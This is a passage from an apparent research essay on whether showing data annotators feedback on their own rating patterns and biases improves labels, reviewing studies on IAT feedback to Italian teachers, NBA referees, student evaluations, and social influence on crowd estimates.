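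The reply has force against the simple lectures but somewhat less against the workshops, where Latham's managers heard about their own tendencies and Pulakos displayed each student's ratings on a flipchart beside the student's first name. But those students saw only a handful of scores for one or two managers, which is too few to establish a habit. The exercise could also mislead them. The experts had scored the second practice manager between 1.5 and 2.8 on all five skills. A student who gave that manager a 2 on every skill would have been within half a point of the experts on average, yet the uniform scores would have fitted the trainer's description of halo. A card based on 200 pairs would be much harder to misread in this way.

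It is unclear whether targeting would prevent the harm. Stamoulis predicted that error training would make ratings worse among people with normal standards and have no effect on those with unusual standards, while frame-of-reference training would mainly help the second group. Frame-of-reference training raised accuracy, but neither kind of training affected the two groups' accuracy as predicted. Hartwell and Campion's study comes closer to testing personal feedback, because interviewers saw their own yearly averages, but nobody could check whether their ratings became more accurate.

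Personal data also leaves Omar's problem unsolved. Every number on his card was correct and about him, but the card could only show that he passed more answers than his colleagues. To improve, he needed to know which four passes were wrong. He also needed to know that he had failed two answers that deserved to pass, an error he could not have fixed by becoming stricter.

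## Showing people their bias towards social groups

Omar's card showed him his pass rate but not which passes were wrong. A card about social groups has the same weakness, and it can also feel like an accusation. Suppose Ines judges cover letters that a chatbot wrote for job applicants. Her card shows that she passed 70 of 100 letters for people with native-sounding names and 60 of 100 for people with immigrant-sounding names. She could close the gap by passing ten more letters from the second group or failing ten more from the first, but the card doesn't show which change would make her labels more accurate.

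The gap could arise without bias if the chatbot wrote worse letters for one group. A company can rule this out by attaching the names to the letters at random. Even then, a ten-point gap based on 100 letters per group could be chance, because its margin of error is about 13 points. Ines alone would have to rate about 350 letters per group for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap.

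Perhaps for this reason, most experiments have not shown people gaps in their own decisions. Some instead gave people their scores on a psychological test of mental associations. Others presented evidence of bias in a profession or a student body, leaving each person to guess whether it applied to them. Only showing Ines a gap in her own decisions would be pattern feedback in the strict sense.

### The Implicit Association Test

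The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort words. Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Stereotypes*, used a version for Italian teachers. Names such as Fatima and Francesca and adjectives such as "smart" and "lazy" appear on a screen, and the teacher sorts each one to the left or the right. In some rounds immigrant names share a side with negative adjectives, and in others they share a side with positive ones. A teacher who associates immigrants with bad qualities should be slower when immigrant names and positive adjectives go together. In simplified form:

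IAT score = (average time when immigrants share a side with positive words − average time when they share a side with negative words) / spread of the person's times

A teacher who averages 950 and 800 milliseconds, with a spread of 300, scores 0.5. By convention, a score from 0.15 to 0.35 indicates a "slight" negative association, and a higher score indicates a "moderate to severe" one. About two-thirds of the teachers in the team's school experiment scored above 0.35.

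The score is an unreliable basis for telling an individual about their own bias. Teachers in the school experiment took the test once with male names and once with female names, and their two scores correlated at only 0.28. Alesina and colleagues point out that 76% of teachers got consistent results from the two tests, but two unrelated tests would agree 68% of the time if each classed 80% of people as biased.

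The IAT's link to behavior is also weak. The team compared teachers' grades, which run from 3 to 10, with national tests that other people mark without knowing the student. Among students with the same test results, immigrants' grades were about 0.10 lower. The estimated gap was 0.06 for teachers with an IAT score of 0 and 0.14 for those with a score of 1, but that difference could be due to chance, though it was somewhat clearer among high-performing students. Each teacher's own grading gap was reliably related to their IAT score only after the researchers corrected for the small number of students used to calculate it.

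Replication Index's blog post *Why You Should Not Trust Your Project Implicit Feedback* goes further. It argues that the labels used by Project Implicit, a website where millions of people have taken the test, look like an individual diagnosis. These labels include "slight" and "strong", although more than 20 years of research have produced no evidence that the test reveals anything people could not learn through introspection. Alesina and colleagues reply that most of the discouraging studies were small and done in the laboratory, and they cite research linking IAT scores to employers' callbacks for job applicants. Both sides could be partly right, since a test can be informative about the average of a thousand teachers but reveal very little about any one of them.

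### Teachers who saw their scores before grading

The school experiment covered 533 teachers in 65 middle schools in northern Italy. All had taken the IAT and could ask for their results, and more than 80% did. The researchers emailed the results shortly before teachers gave their January grades in a random half of the schools, and just afterwards in the other half. They took the grades from administrative records, and the teachers did not know that anyone would study the grades.

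In the schools where teachers were offered their IAT results late, native students averaged 7.03 and immigrants 6.37. Offering the results early made the gap 0.35 points smaller, because immigrants' grades were about 0.20 higher and natives' about 0.15 lower. In the late schools, 22% of immigrants had a failing grade, and the share was five or six percentage points lower in the early schools. Teachers could adjust January grades because these are usually averages of earlier marks, which teachers can round up or down. The researchers think natives' grades fell because teachers grade students relative to the rest of the class, and because the IAT itself compares the two groups.

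Students take no national test in January, so nobody could check whether the new grades were more accurate. There are signs that teachers overcorrected. Teachers grade differently in June, and the researchers estimated that the January effect would equal about 0.23 points on the June grades, more than twice the 0.10-point gap between immigrant and native students with the same test results. In earlier years, teachers with high IAT scores had graded native students no differently from other teachers, so it is unclear what error the lower grades for native students corrected.

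But the comparison is rough. Teachers rarely fail anyone in June, which may hide bias against weaker students. Among stronger students, the gap was 0.18. The experimental estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from about 0.13 to 0.57 before conversion to June grades.

Taking the test can't explain the result, because both groups took it. But the email also reminded teachers about stereotypes just before they graded, and a general reminder might have worked equally well.

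### A personal score or a general warning

Alesina's team tested this online with 179 other teachers. All of them received a message about implicit bias in society and the harm it can do to students, and 91 also received their own IAT result. About three weeks later, they graded ten short tests, to which the researchers had randomly assigned four immigrant names and six native names. Fair grading would therefore produce no gap, on average, between the grades for immigrant and native names. The final analysis covered 146 teachers and 1,460 tests.

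Overall, seeing a personal score made almost no difference to the gap, but the effect depended on the score. The table shows the team's estimates of how many points higher teachers graded tests with immigrant names than equally good tests with native names.

| Teacher's IAT score | General message only | General message and own score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | +0.42 | −0.16 |
| 0.70 (average) | +0.12 | +0.14 |
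| 1 (strong bias) | −0.01 | +0.26 |

Among the teachers with no measured bias, those who received only the general message favored immigrants, while those who also saw their own scores did not (the −0.16 is statistically indistinguishable from zero). The first group was probably compensating for a bias the message had led them to suspect, while the second learned from their scores that they had no need to. This supports the argument that personal feedback, unlike a general warning, can show people that they have nothing to fix. The evidence is thin, though, because only about 28 of the 146 teachers scored below 0.35, and they were split between the two groups.

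Alesina and colleagues conclude that personal feedback works better than a general message for teachers with strong stereotypes, because those teachers raised immigrants' grades only when they saw their own scores. The results in the table are less encouraging if the aim is equal grades for equal work. Teachers with a score of 1 treated the two groups alike after the general message, and seeing their scores led them to favor immigrants. Only teachers who scored above 1 marked immigrants down after the general message alone. Every group in the experiment received a message, so we can't tell how biased the grading would have been without one.

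The teachers had also guessed their results in advance, and about 80% expected less bias than the test reported. These surprised teachers accounted for most of the response. But 94% of teachers whose scores showed moderate or severe bias were surprised, so the data can't separate the effect of surprise from that of a bad score. In the schools, too, the response was stronger among teachers who had said that immigrants should have an equal chance at jobs, and who may have learned more from a bad result. The researchers warn that teachers whose stereotypes never affected their grades might also react, and so discriminate in favor of immigrants.

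### Doubting the result

Many people reject their results on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In *Caught in the Middle*, Howell, Gaither and Ratliff (2015) used existing data to study how Black, white and biracial people responded to their results on a race IAT. People were generally defensive when their results differed from the attitudes they had reported. Among white people and Black people, those whose results were more pro-white than their reported attitudes were especially defensive. *Defensive Responding to IAT Feedback* (2017) reports a similar link between defensiveness and mismatched results in 219,426 existing records and an experiment with 1,225 people.

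*Internal conflict and prejudice-regulation* (Rothman, Vitriol and Moskowitz, 2022) tested how people react to being told they are biased. In two samples, a total of 507 white Americans took a race Implicit Association Test. The researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that they were biased, regardless of how they had performed, and gave the others no result. Those told they were biased rated the test as less valid, credible and objective. The more people dismissed the test, the less they acknowledged bias in themselves and others. People who reported strong positive and negative emotions at the same time were less dismissive, but the researchers measured these emotions rather than inducing them, so the emotions may not be the cause.

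It is debatable whether such doubt is defensive. Rothman's participants doubted a result that the researchers had made up. Replication Index's *Interpreting discrepancies between Self-Perceptions and IAT scores* (2022) criticizes Howell and colleagues for assuming that the test reveals an attitude distinct from the one people report. If the test is often wrong, someone who knows their own views has good reason to distrust a surprising score. A company that treated every objection to its report cards as denial would miss a chance to find errors in them.

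These studies measured what people thought of the test but not how they later judged others. The Italian teachers changed how they graded after getting their scores, whatever they thought of the test. They had asked for their results and received them privately, which may have made the results easier to act on. Ines would find it harder to dismiss a gap in her own labels than a difference of 150 milliseconds in a sorting task. She could still object that one group's letters were worse, unless the company had assigned names to the letters at random.

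Taking such a test may also harm social interactions. *Completing the Implicit Association Test Reduces Positive Intergroup Interaction Behavior* reports two experiments in which white people took a race IAT before meeting people from another group, and the people they met felt less positively regarded. Annotators seldom meet the people they judge, but a similar effect could harm their interactions with colleagues.

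### Basketball referees and public evidence of bias

In May 2007, American newspapers and sports channels reported a study which found that National Basketball Association (NBA) referees called more fouls on players of a different race. The *New York Times* put the study on its front page, and stars including LeBron James and Kobe Bryant commented on it. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) examined whether the referees' bias changed after this coverage.

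They compared the fouls called on each player when all the referees were from the other racial group with those called when all the referees were from the player's own group. The method accounts for differences in how often players foul and how strict referees are. Players were called for about 4.4 fouls per 48 minutes, the length of a game.

| Seasons starting in | Extra fouls per 48 minutes with other-race referees | Plausible range |
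|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| 2003–2006 (before publicity) | 0.230 | 0.05 to 0.41 |
| 2007–2010 (after publicity) | −0.0002 | −0.17 to 0.17 |

Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because the bias appeared again in new seasons before the news broke (middle row). But the evidence that the bias then disappeared is weaker than it looks from the last estimate. The fall of 0.230 is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the plausible range for the later seasons includes a bias almost as large as the original one. A decline is still more likely, because a separate test on yearly estimates found a significant shift in 2007.

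The researchers looked for signs that the league had caused the change. The referees who left were no more biased than those who stayed, new referees were no less biased, and the share of mixed-race crews did not rise after 2007. League officials said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. The working paper therefore favors the explanation that individual referees changed how they made decisions. The version published in 2018 under the same title, *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, also allows that players may have adapted or that referees may have felt pressure from the league. It compares the result to a Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behavior because someone is observing them.

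Referees did not learn from this publicity how biased their own calls were. Pope and colleagues leave open whether private feedback would be as effective. Private feedback would give each referee more relevant information but far less public pressure, so the study is weak evidence of how it would affect their calls.

### The same warning at two universities

*Reducing discrimination in the field* (Boring and Philippe, 2021) compared a reminder to avoid bias with the same reminder plus evidence of bias among earlier students. First-year students at a French university rated their seminar teachers on a four-level scale. Students on three campuses got an email asking them to judge the teaching and not the teacher's gender, age or ethnicity. On two other campuses, the email also described how earlier students at the university had rated women lower than men, although women's and men's classes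 did equally well in final exams. For instance, in otherwise similar circumstances, male students gave a male teacher the top rating 42% of the time and a female teacher 30%. Students on the last two campuses got no email.

The reminder had no significant effect on overall ratings. The evidence raised women's ratings by about 0.30 points relative to the campuses without an email (plausible range 0.08 to 0.52) and did not noticeably change men's. Most of the change came from male students. The gains appeared larger for women whose students later did well in anonymously marked exams. That would be a sign that students judged teaching better rather than just rating every woman higher, but the difference between stronger and weaker teachers could be chance.

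The study covered only seven campuses, so local differences could have influenced the results. The two campuses that received the evidence were also the only ones with a clear gender gap initially, so they had more room to improve. The researchers emailed only half of the students there, but ratings by the other half changed about as much. Several students recalled discussing the email with friends, so an annotator who reads a card alone might respond less.

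A similar message backfired in Spain. In *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching*, Ayllón and Zamora (2025) randomly divided 14,164 students at the University of Girona into three groups. One group received a link to a video about implicit bias in general. Another received a link to one explaining that women get lower ratings for equally good teaching and that this bias often comes from male students. The third group received neither link.

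The general video lowered men's ratings by 0.07 on a five-point scale and women's by 0.03. The difference between those two declines is small enough to be due to chance, though Ayllón and Zamora conclude that the video narrowed the gender gap. The more specific video led male students to rate women 0.13 points lower than male students in the third group did. The effect was strongest in nursing and in education and psychology, where men are a minority. The videos had only 1,238 views among the 9,433 students who received a link, so the effect on those who watched may have been larger.

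The French email also singled out male students, so blaming a group can't by itself explain the backlash. The French students saw figures from their own university, while the Spanish video cited the general academic literature. Students might more easily resent the Spanish message as an accusation about somebody else's behavior, but no experiment has isolated this difference. The French university also required students to submit ratings, whereas only about a third of the Girona students submitted them.

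Results for simpler warnings have been just as hard to reproduce. *Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching* (2019), an American experiment, found that adding anti-bias language to the rating form raised ratings in two large classes taught by women and made no difference in two taught by men. Mitchem, Rupnow and Jaeger (2025), in *Replication of an Intervention to Mitigate Gender Bias in Student Evaluations*, extended the approach to a whole biology department and did not consistently get the same result. An annotation company can't assume a warning that worked on one team will work on the next, particularly if the warning names the annotators thought to be biased.

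### Seeing one's own ratings as an algorithm's

The closest experiments to a report card on social bias are in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), by Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge. *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* (Morewedge, 2024) describes the procedure. In nine experiments, participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. They saw useful information, such as star ratings, along with a photograph or name that revealed the person's age, gender, attractiveness or race. They then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings. The researchers told them which irrelevant feature might have influenced the ratings in the summary and asked how much it had influenced them.

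People saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the ratings were identical and the researchers had only said that an algorithm produced them. Offering money for accurate answers did not remove the difference. People saw as much bias in an algorithm trained on their decisions as in the decisions of other participants, so they were not simply harsher on machines. They also did not think that algorithms relied more on legitimate information such as star ratings.

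Morewedge attributes this to a bias blind spot. People who check themselves for bias tend to search their memory for prejudiced thoughts and find none. They can't search someone else's memory, so they judge other people by the pattern of their decisions. Attributing people's own ratings to an algorithm makes them look at those ratings in the same way. It may also feel less threatening, because they can blame the algorithm.

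In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings they were shown. Everyone saw their own ratings, but some believed an algorithm had produced them. Those people made more corrections, and their final ratings were less biased. This is unusually direct evidence that how a pattern is presented affects whether people act on it. But the participants were revising old ratings after learning exactly what to look for, and it is unknown whether they would have rated the next driver differently.

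A company could use the idea without deceiving anyone. It could train a small model on Ines's labels, have the model judge the same cover letters under both kinds of name, and show her the letters where changing the name changed the model's verdict. This would give her particular letters to reconsider, rather than only a gap of 70 to 60. The model could still reproduce a gap that arose by chance in her labels, so it would need at least as much data as the original comparison.

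The company would also have to make clear that annotators should check the model's verdicts. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments in which people became more biased after interacting with a biased algorithm. The shift was as large as the gain in accuracy they got from an accurate algorithm, but they thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less.

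## Comparison with other annotators and the loss of disagreement

Colleagues can pass on their mistakes just as a biased algorithm can. The second column of Ines's report card shows that a typical colleague gives an average score of 3.4 and chooses the longer answer 58% of the time. If everyone on the team gets such a card and moves towards those figures, their labels will become more alike. Whether the labels also improve depends on what the annotators converge on.

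### What annotators can converge on

Annotators can converge on the truth, on a written standard, or on the group's average. Only convergence on the truth is an improvement by definition. Converging on a written standard helps if the standard describes what the company needs. For example, annotators who follow a rule to prefer the more cautious answer could agree on labels that most users would dislike. The group's average may be closer to the truth than Ines's labels are, or further away.

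Agreement between annotators rises in all three cases, so we can't tell from it which one has happened. Ines would probably do well to follow her colleagues on length, because their 58% is close to the experts' 55% on the check pairs. The card has no expert figure for average score, and her 2.9 could be nearer the truth than their 3.4.

### Better annotators, worse average

Companies that collect several labels for each item count on the annotators' mistakes cancelling out. For majority votes, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions: each person must be right more often than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. For scores, a formula shows how much correlation costs:

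error variance of the average = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here σ² is the variance of one rater's errors, ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, and n is the number of raters. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the formula reduces to σ²/n. If ρ is 1, everyone makes the same errors and the average is no more accurate than one rater's rating.

Suppose five annotators make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, so the error variance of their average is 0.20. They then compare their judgments, which cuts each annotator's error variance to 0.6 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5. The error variance of their average rises to 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 0.36, so the average is less accurate even though each annotator is more accurate.

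The result depends on how many scores the company buys for each answer:

| Scores per answer | Independent errors | After comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

Comparing annotators with one another improves label quality when each answer has one or two scores but harms it when there are three or more. No number of annotators can bring the error variance below 0.30.

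The formula leaves out any bias that everyone shares. If all the annotators score an answer half a point too high, that adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared error in every cell of the table, and convergence doesn't remove it. Three annotators who give 1, 3 and 5 to an answer that deserves a 4 have an average of 3. If each moves halfway to that average, their scores become 2, 3 and 4, which still average 3. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes this danger in biased crowds, where people's estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong answer and the result looks like agreement.

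Comparison need not make the average worse, because if everyone moves the same fraction of the way to the group's average, that average doesn't change. For the five annotators, an individual error variance of 0.6 would then go with a correlation of only about 0.17, and the error variance of the average would remain 0.20. For the correlation to reach 0.5, something else has to push people in the same direction, such as one persuasive colleague or a shared shortcut like "choose the longer one". With pattern feedback, the shortcut is the bigger worry, because Ines's card doesn't show what label anyone else gave a particular answer. If she and Omar adjust their averages by changing different labels, they may not agree more often.

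### Students who saw each other's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. In groups of twelve, 144 students in Zurich estimated facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for every estimate close to the truth, but nothing for agreeing with the others. The students could not talk to each other. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing about the others' answers.

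When people saw others' estimates, their own became much less diverse, while the error of the group's combined estimate barely changed. The estimates also shifted so that the true value lay closer to the edge of the group's range. An indicator of this runs from 6, when the true value lies between the two middle estimates, to 0, when it lies outside all twelve. Seeing others' estimates lowered it by about one point. Students who saw them nevertheless became more confident than those who did not. A company that used agreement and confidence as signs of quality would have wrongly concluded that the estimates had improved.

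Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the students' own estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this but said that it followed from simple arithmetic:

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity

All errors are squared, and diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from the group's average. If the group's error stays the same and diversity falls, average individual error must also fall, even though the group's average is no more accurate than before. By the same equation, the five annotators' average individual error falls from 1.00 (0.20 group error + 0.80 diversity) to 0.60 (0.36 + 0.24), while their group error rises.

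Farrell and Lorenz's team mostly studied different questions. A company that uses one person's label for each item should care about individual error, as Farrell did, while one that averages five labels should care about the group's error. Even for the second company, the result of Lorenz's experiment is milder than the paper's title suggests. The combined estimates did not get significantly worse, though the groups lost most of the benefit of asking twelve people instead of one.

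The group average that some students saw was also a poor summary of the guesses. The first estimates of the number of murders averaged 838, when the true number was 198, because a few people had guessed far too high. The researchers therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives huge guesses less weight and came to 174. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions, so the inflated averages happened to pull people in the right direction. Averages of scores from 1 to 5 can't be so far off.

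Figures from *Earlier social information has a stronger influence on judgments* illustrate how the problem could arise with right-or-wrong labels. Participants were right 69.1% of the time on their own. When they also saw information from other people, they were right 83.6% of the time if it was correct and 46.5% if it was wrong, or 72.6% overall, which implies that the information was correct about 70% of the time. If five such people voted and their errors were otherwise independent, the majority would be right about 82% of the time if they worked alone and about 81% if they all saw the same information. The shared information would therefore make each voter three or four percentage points more accurate without improving the majority vote.

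### Who moves the average

Later work has tried to explain why comparison helps some groups and hurts others. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model that reproduces earlier experimental results, and concludes that there is no general answer because the effect depends on how diverse and accurate the group was to begin with. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, add the role of influence:

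shift in the group's average / spread of first estimates = inequality of influence × correlation between influence and first estimate

If everyone has equal influence, the right side is zero and the average doesn't change. If the most influential annotators are also the most lenient, the average rises, which helps only if it was too low. Pilgrim and Becker reanalyzed 2,236 group trials from six earlier papers. Estimates became more alike in 90% of the trials, and individuals usually became more accurate even when their group's average got worse.

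Becker and Brackbill found in 2017 that comparison reliably improved the group's estimate when everyone had the same number of contacts. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) explains that the more accurate people revised their estimates less, and the others moved towards them. Annotators would benefit in the same way only if the most accurate among them were also the least willing to change their labels. Ines is 85% confident but right 65% of the time, so she might keep a label she should change.

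Discussion gives talkative or persuasive people more influence than an exchange of numbers does. Becker and colleagues suggest predicting whether that will help by counting how many people's first estimates lie on the same side of the average as the truth. Suppose four annotators score an answer 2, 2, 2 and 5, for an average of 2.75. If the right score is 2, three of the four would pull the average towards it. If the right score is 4, only one would, and a discussion led by a randomly chosen member would probably make the average worse. A company needs to know the right score to do this count, but it could do it on check items and hope that the other items are similar.

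Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that unequal influence helped mainly when a few first estimates were extremely high. Those estimates distort the average, so the group does better by following almost any one member. Annotators using a five-point scale are closer to the opposite case, in which groups did better when nobody dominated. This is one reason not to rely too much on experiments in which discussion beat averaging.

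A group's accuracy also depends on what its members exchange. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, recorded online chats in which groups of four estimated quantities together. A group guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower could average its members' guesses or picture a building of 100 floors, each 3.5 meters high. In an experiment with 240 people, groups told to break problems into parts were more accurate than groups told to combine their first guesses. The colleagues' column on Ines's card gives her only a number to combine. Annotators might do better to discuss whether an answer is correct, complete and clear before scoring it, though tone or tact may be harder to divide into parts than the height of a tower.

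### Seeing how colleagues weigh the evidence

In most of these experiments, people saw each other's answers to the same question. Sengupta and Te'eni (1993), in *Cognitive Feedback in GDSS*, came closer to normative feedback by showing people how their colleagues weighed the evidence. (GDSS, or group decision support systems, are software that helps groups reach decisions.) Ninety students, in groups of three, rated job applicants based on work experience, test scores and education. Each member first learned to favor a different one of these cues, so that the groups began in disagreement.

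All the students could see the other two members' ratings and revise their own before the three met to agree on joint ratings. In half of the groups, students also saw bars showing each member's weights, how consistently each member applied them, and how closely the members' weights matched. Each block in the table covers ten applicants.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
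| Similarity of weights, with bars | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Similarity of weights, without bars | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Consistency, with bars | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Consistency, without bars | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The groups converged almost as much without the bars, and the difference could be due to chance. Talking with colleagues and seeing their ratings was apparently enough to make the groups converge. A company that holds weekly meetings may therefore have already made its annotators' judgments more alike, and removing the colleagues' column from the report card would not undo that.

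The bars made people more consistent. Without them, consistency dropped in the second block, probably because people gave up their old weights before they had settled on new ones. Ines's labels might likewise become more erratic for a while after she sees her card. But the benefit of the bars is hard to interpret, because the software also displayed the ratings each person would have given with perfect consistency, and people could revise their ratings for the same applicants before the researchers measured anything. Some may have copied the displayed ratings. People with the bars also revised their ratings more often, 3.5 times per block against 1.9, and spent longer on each revision, which an annotator on piece rates would be reluctant to do.

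There was no correct rating for any applicant, so Sengupta and Te'eni could not measure accuracy. They treated convergence as useful because it makes agreement easier to reach. That reasoning suits a committee that must hire one person, but it applies less to annotators whose employer wants thirty separate opinions.

### Crowdworkers who saw the spread of answers

In *Learning from the Crowd*, Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues (2016) asked 240 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark which ingredients in photographs of meals contain protein, fat, carbohydrate and fiber. A dietitian supplied the correct answers. Each worker judged five meals without feedback, then ten with it, then five more without. The feedback was about individual meals, not the workers' habits.

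| Feedback during the middle ten meals | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.6 |
| Dietitian's answer with an explanation | +7.5 |
| Other workers' majority verdict (right or wrong) | −0.2 |
| The same, with the number of votes | −0.4 |
| Other workers' most popular answer | +1.6 |
| All of the other workers' answers and how common each was | +3.0 |

Workers started at about 76%. Only the dietitian's feedback and the full spread of answers produced gains that differed reliably from zero. The evidence for the full spread is modest, because Mamykina and colleagues compared each gain with zero and not with the group that got no feedback, and with six groups tested, one result of this strength could well be chance. The full spread's advantage over the most popular answer alone is also small enough to be chance.

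Such an advantage would make sense, though, because in this task the minority answers contained knowledge that the majority lacked. The most popular answer matched the dietitian's for only 45% of the ingredients. Workers seldom added a wrong nutrient but often left one out. Nuts contain fat, protein, carbohydrate and fiber, yet just 4% of workers marked all four, and the most common answer was fat and protein. A worker who saw only that answer would have learned to leave out carbohydrate and fiber, while one who saw all the answers would also have noticed that some people marked carbohydrate, and might have asked why.

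Ines's card could use the same idea by showing the range of her colleagues' average scores instead of one typical figure. If they run from 2.7 to 4.1, her average of 2.9 looks much less like a fault.

### Disagreement as error or as information

No expert can settle whether a comment is offensive the way a dietitian can settle what is in a walnut. Some researchers treat disagreement about such labels as error to reduce, while others treat it as information about people's different values.

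Those who see disagreement as error can point out that much of it has nothing to do with values. Annotators hurry, miss sarcasm or read a definition differently. *Annotator in the Loop* describes two pilots in which crowdworkers looked for qualities such as compassion and moral outrage in online comments. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities in the first pilot, and from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second, after the researchers had refined the definitions. In the main project, one annotator said that some comments were hard to understand without knowing much about Canadian politics or Catholic teaching. People also disagree with themselves, as Markiewicz's annotators did, and a label that someone drops within weeks is weak evidence of a deeply held value. Labels that depend on which annotator happens to get the comment can also be unfair, because two users who write the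 same thing may receive different treatment.

For the other side, *Annotator in the Loop* cites Aroyo and Welty, who argued in 2015 for replacing the idea of one correct interpretation with "crowd truth", which uses many people's labels to map the range of reasonable readings. A majority vote discards that range. Suppose a comment offends one person in five, possibly all members of the group it insults. If five randomly chosen annotators vote on it, they will label it inoffensive 94% of the time, and it will then look the same in the data as a comment that offends nobody.

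Two works from 2026 strengthen this case. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* mostly stood by their own scores for meaning but disagreed with one another. Coyne treats high agreement as a possible warning sign when annotators represent a divided public. *Annotator in the Loop* illustrates the risk, since none of its seven annotators described themselves as politically centrist or right of center. Their higher agreement about moral outrage may partly reflect shared politics as well as clear definitions.

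Both sides are right about some disagreements, and a company can partly tell which. If an annotator's label changes when the item comes up again, the original label was probably noise or a close call. If it stays the same, the annotator may hold a different value or may be consistently misreading the definition, and the simplest way to find out which is to ask for a reason. *Annotator in the Loop* describes giving annotators figures on the previous week's work. The figures showed which qualities people disagreed about most, but the researchers needed discussions to learn why.

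### An annotator who flags more than average

Noor, another invented annotator, belongs to a religious minority that many of the comments mention. She flags 60 of 200 comments as offensive, while a typical colleague flags 36. Her card reads "You: 30%. Colleagues: 18%."

The card looks the same under three different explanations. Noor may be making errors, perhaps by flagging harsh criticism of her religion when the company's policy covers only slurs and threats. In that case the company should explain the rule to her, with examples. Or the extra 24 comments may contain coded insults that her colleagues don't recognize, and the colleagues are missing offensive comments. Or everyone may understand both the comments and the policy, which asks whether a reasonable reader would take offense, but disagree about what is reasonable.

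Comparison with the average also puts the pressure to change on the minority, even when the majority is wrong. Noor sees a gap and may start to doubt her judgment, while each of her colleagues sees a figure close to the average and has no reason to reconsider. She may well move towards the average, as Hartwell and Campion's interviewers did after seeing little else, and as Lorenz's students did with no reward for conforming. Noor might also worry that the company will take an unusual flagging rate for carelessness.

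How much the company would gain if Noor conformed depends on how it uses her labels. If it takes a majority vote of five, her vote matters only when the other four split evenly. For a comment that one colleague in ten would flag, this happens about 5% of the time, so correcting her would hardly change the final labels. If the company keeps every annotator's label to record how opinions differ, correcting her would remove some of the disagreement it is paying to record. Correction is most justified when each comment gets a single label, because Noor's extra flags then go straight into the data. Even then, the company could have a second person check those 24 comments before telling her to flag less.

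The company could also ask annotators separately whether a comment breaks the policy and whether they personally find it offensive. The people who wrote the policy can answer the first question, so the company could show Noor the comments where her answers differed from theirs and show her colleagues the insults they missed, with the reasons in both cases. The second question asks for Noor's own view, so the company should not show her the colleagues' figures until she has finished.

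## Experiments with crowdworkers and preference annotators

Most of the evidence so far comes from students, teachers, examiners and interviewers. Other experiments studied people whose work is closer to Noor's and Ines's, who judge items online for small payments or choose between two things an AI system did. These experiments tested corrections on single items, other people's verdicts, scoring guides and rules for choosing. None gave annotators a summary of their own labels, so they are only indirect evidence of what such a summary would do.

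### Feedback that changed strictness but not accuracy

Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, ran two experiments with 949 and 910 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers read short profiles of criminal defendants, including their race, age and current charge, and estimated the chance that each would reoffend within two years. Workers earned up to five cents extra per defendant, depending on the Brier score of their estimate.

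The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of seven versions of the task. The basic version only asked for an estimate. Three versions made workers rethink their first estimate by considering the opposite conclusion, spending at least 15 more seconds on the profile, or judging an imaginary defendant who was identical except for race. The other three gave feedback, which was either the majority prediction of earlier workers, a statistical model's estimate, or whether the defendant had reoffended. The feedback covered one defendant at a time, so even workers who learned the outcome of every case had to work out for themselves whether they were too harsh overall.

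Accuracy did not differ reliably between the versions in either experiment, but strictness did. Workers who saw earlier workers' predictions expected more defendants to reoffend than most other groups did, while those who saw the model's estimates tended to be lenient. Duan and colleagues suggest that people moved towards whatever they were shown, since, compared with workers in the basic version, the earlier workers had predicted reoffending more often and the model had predicted it less often. Epping's team saw a similar shift when they changed the share of cancerous cells among their known-answer images. A company that adds feedback to improve accuracy may therefore change its annotators' strictness instead, and it won't notice unless it measures both.

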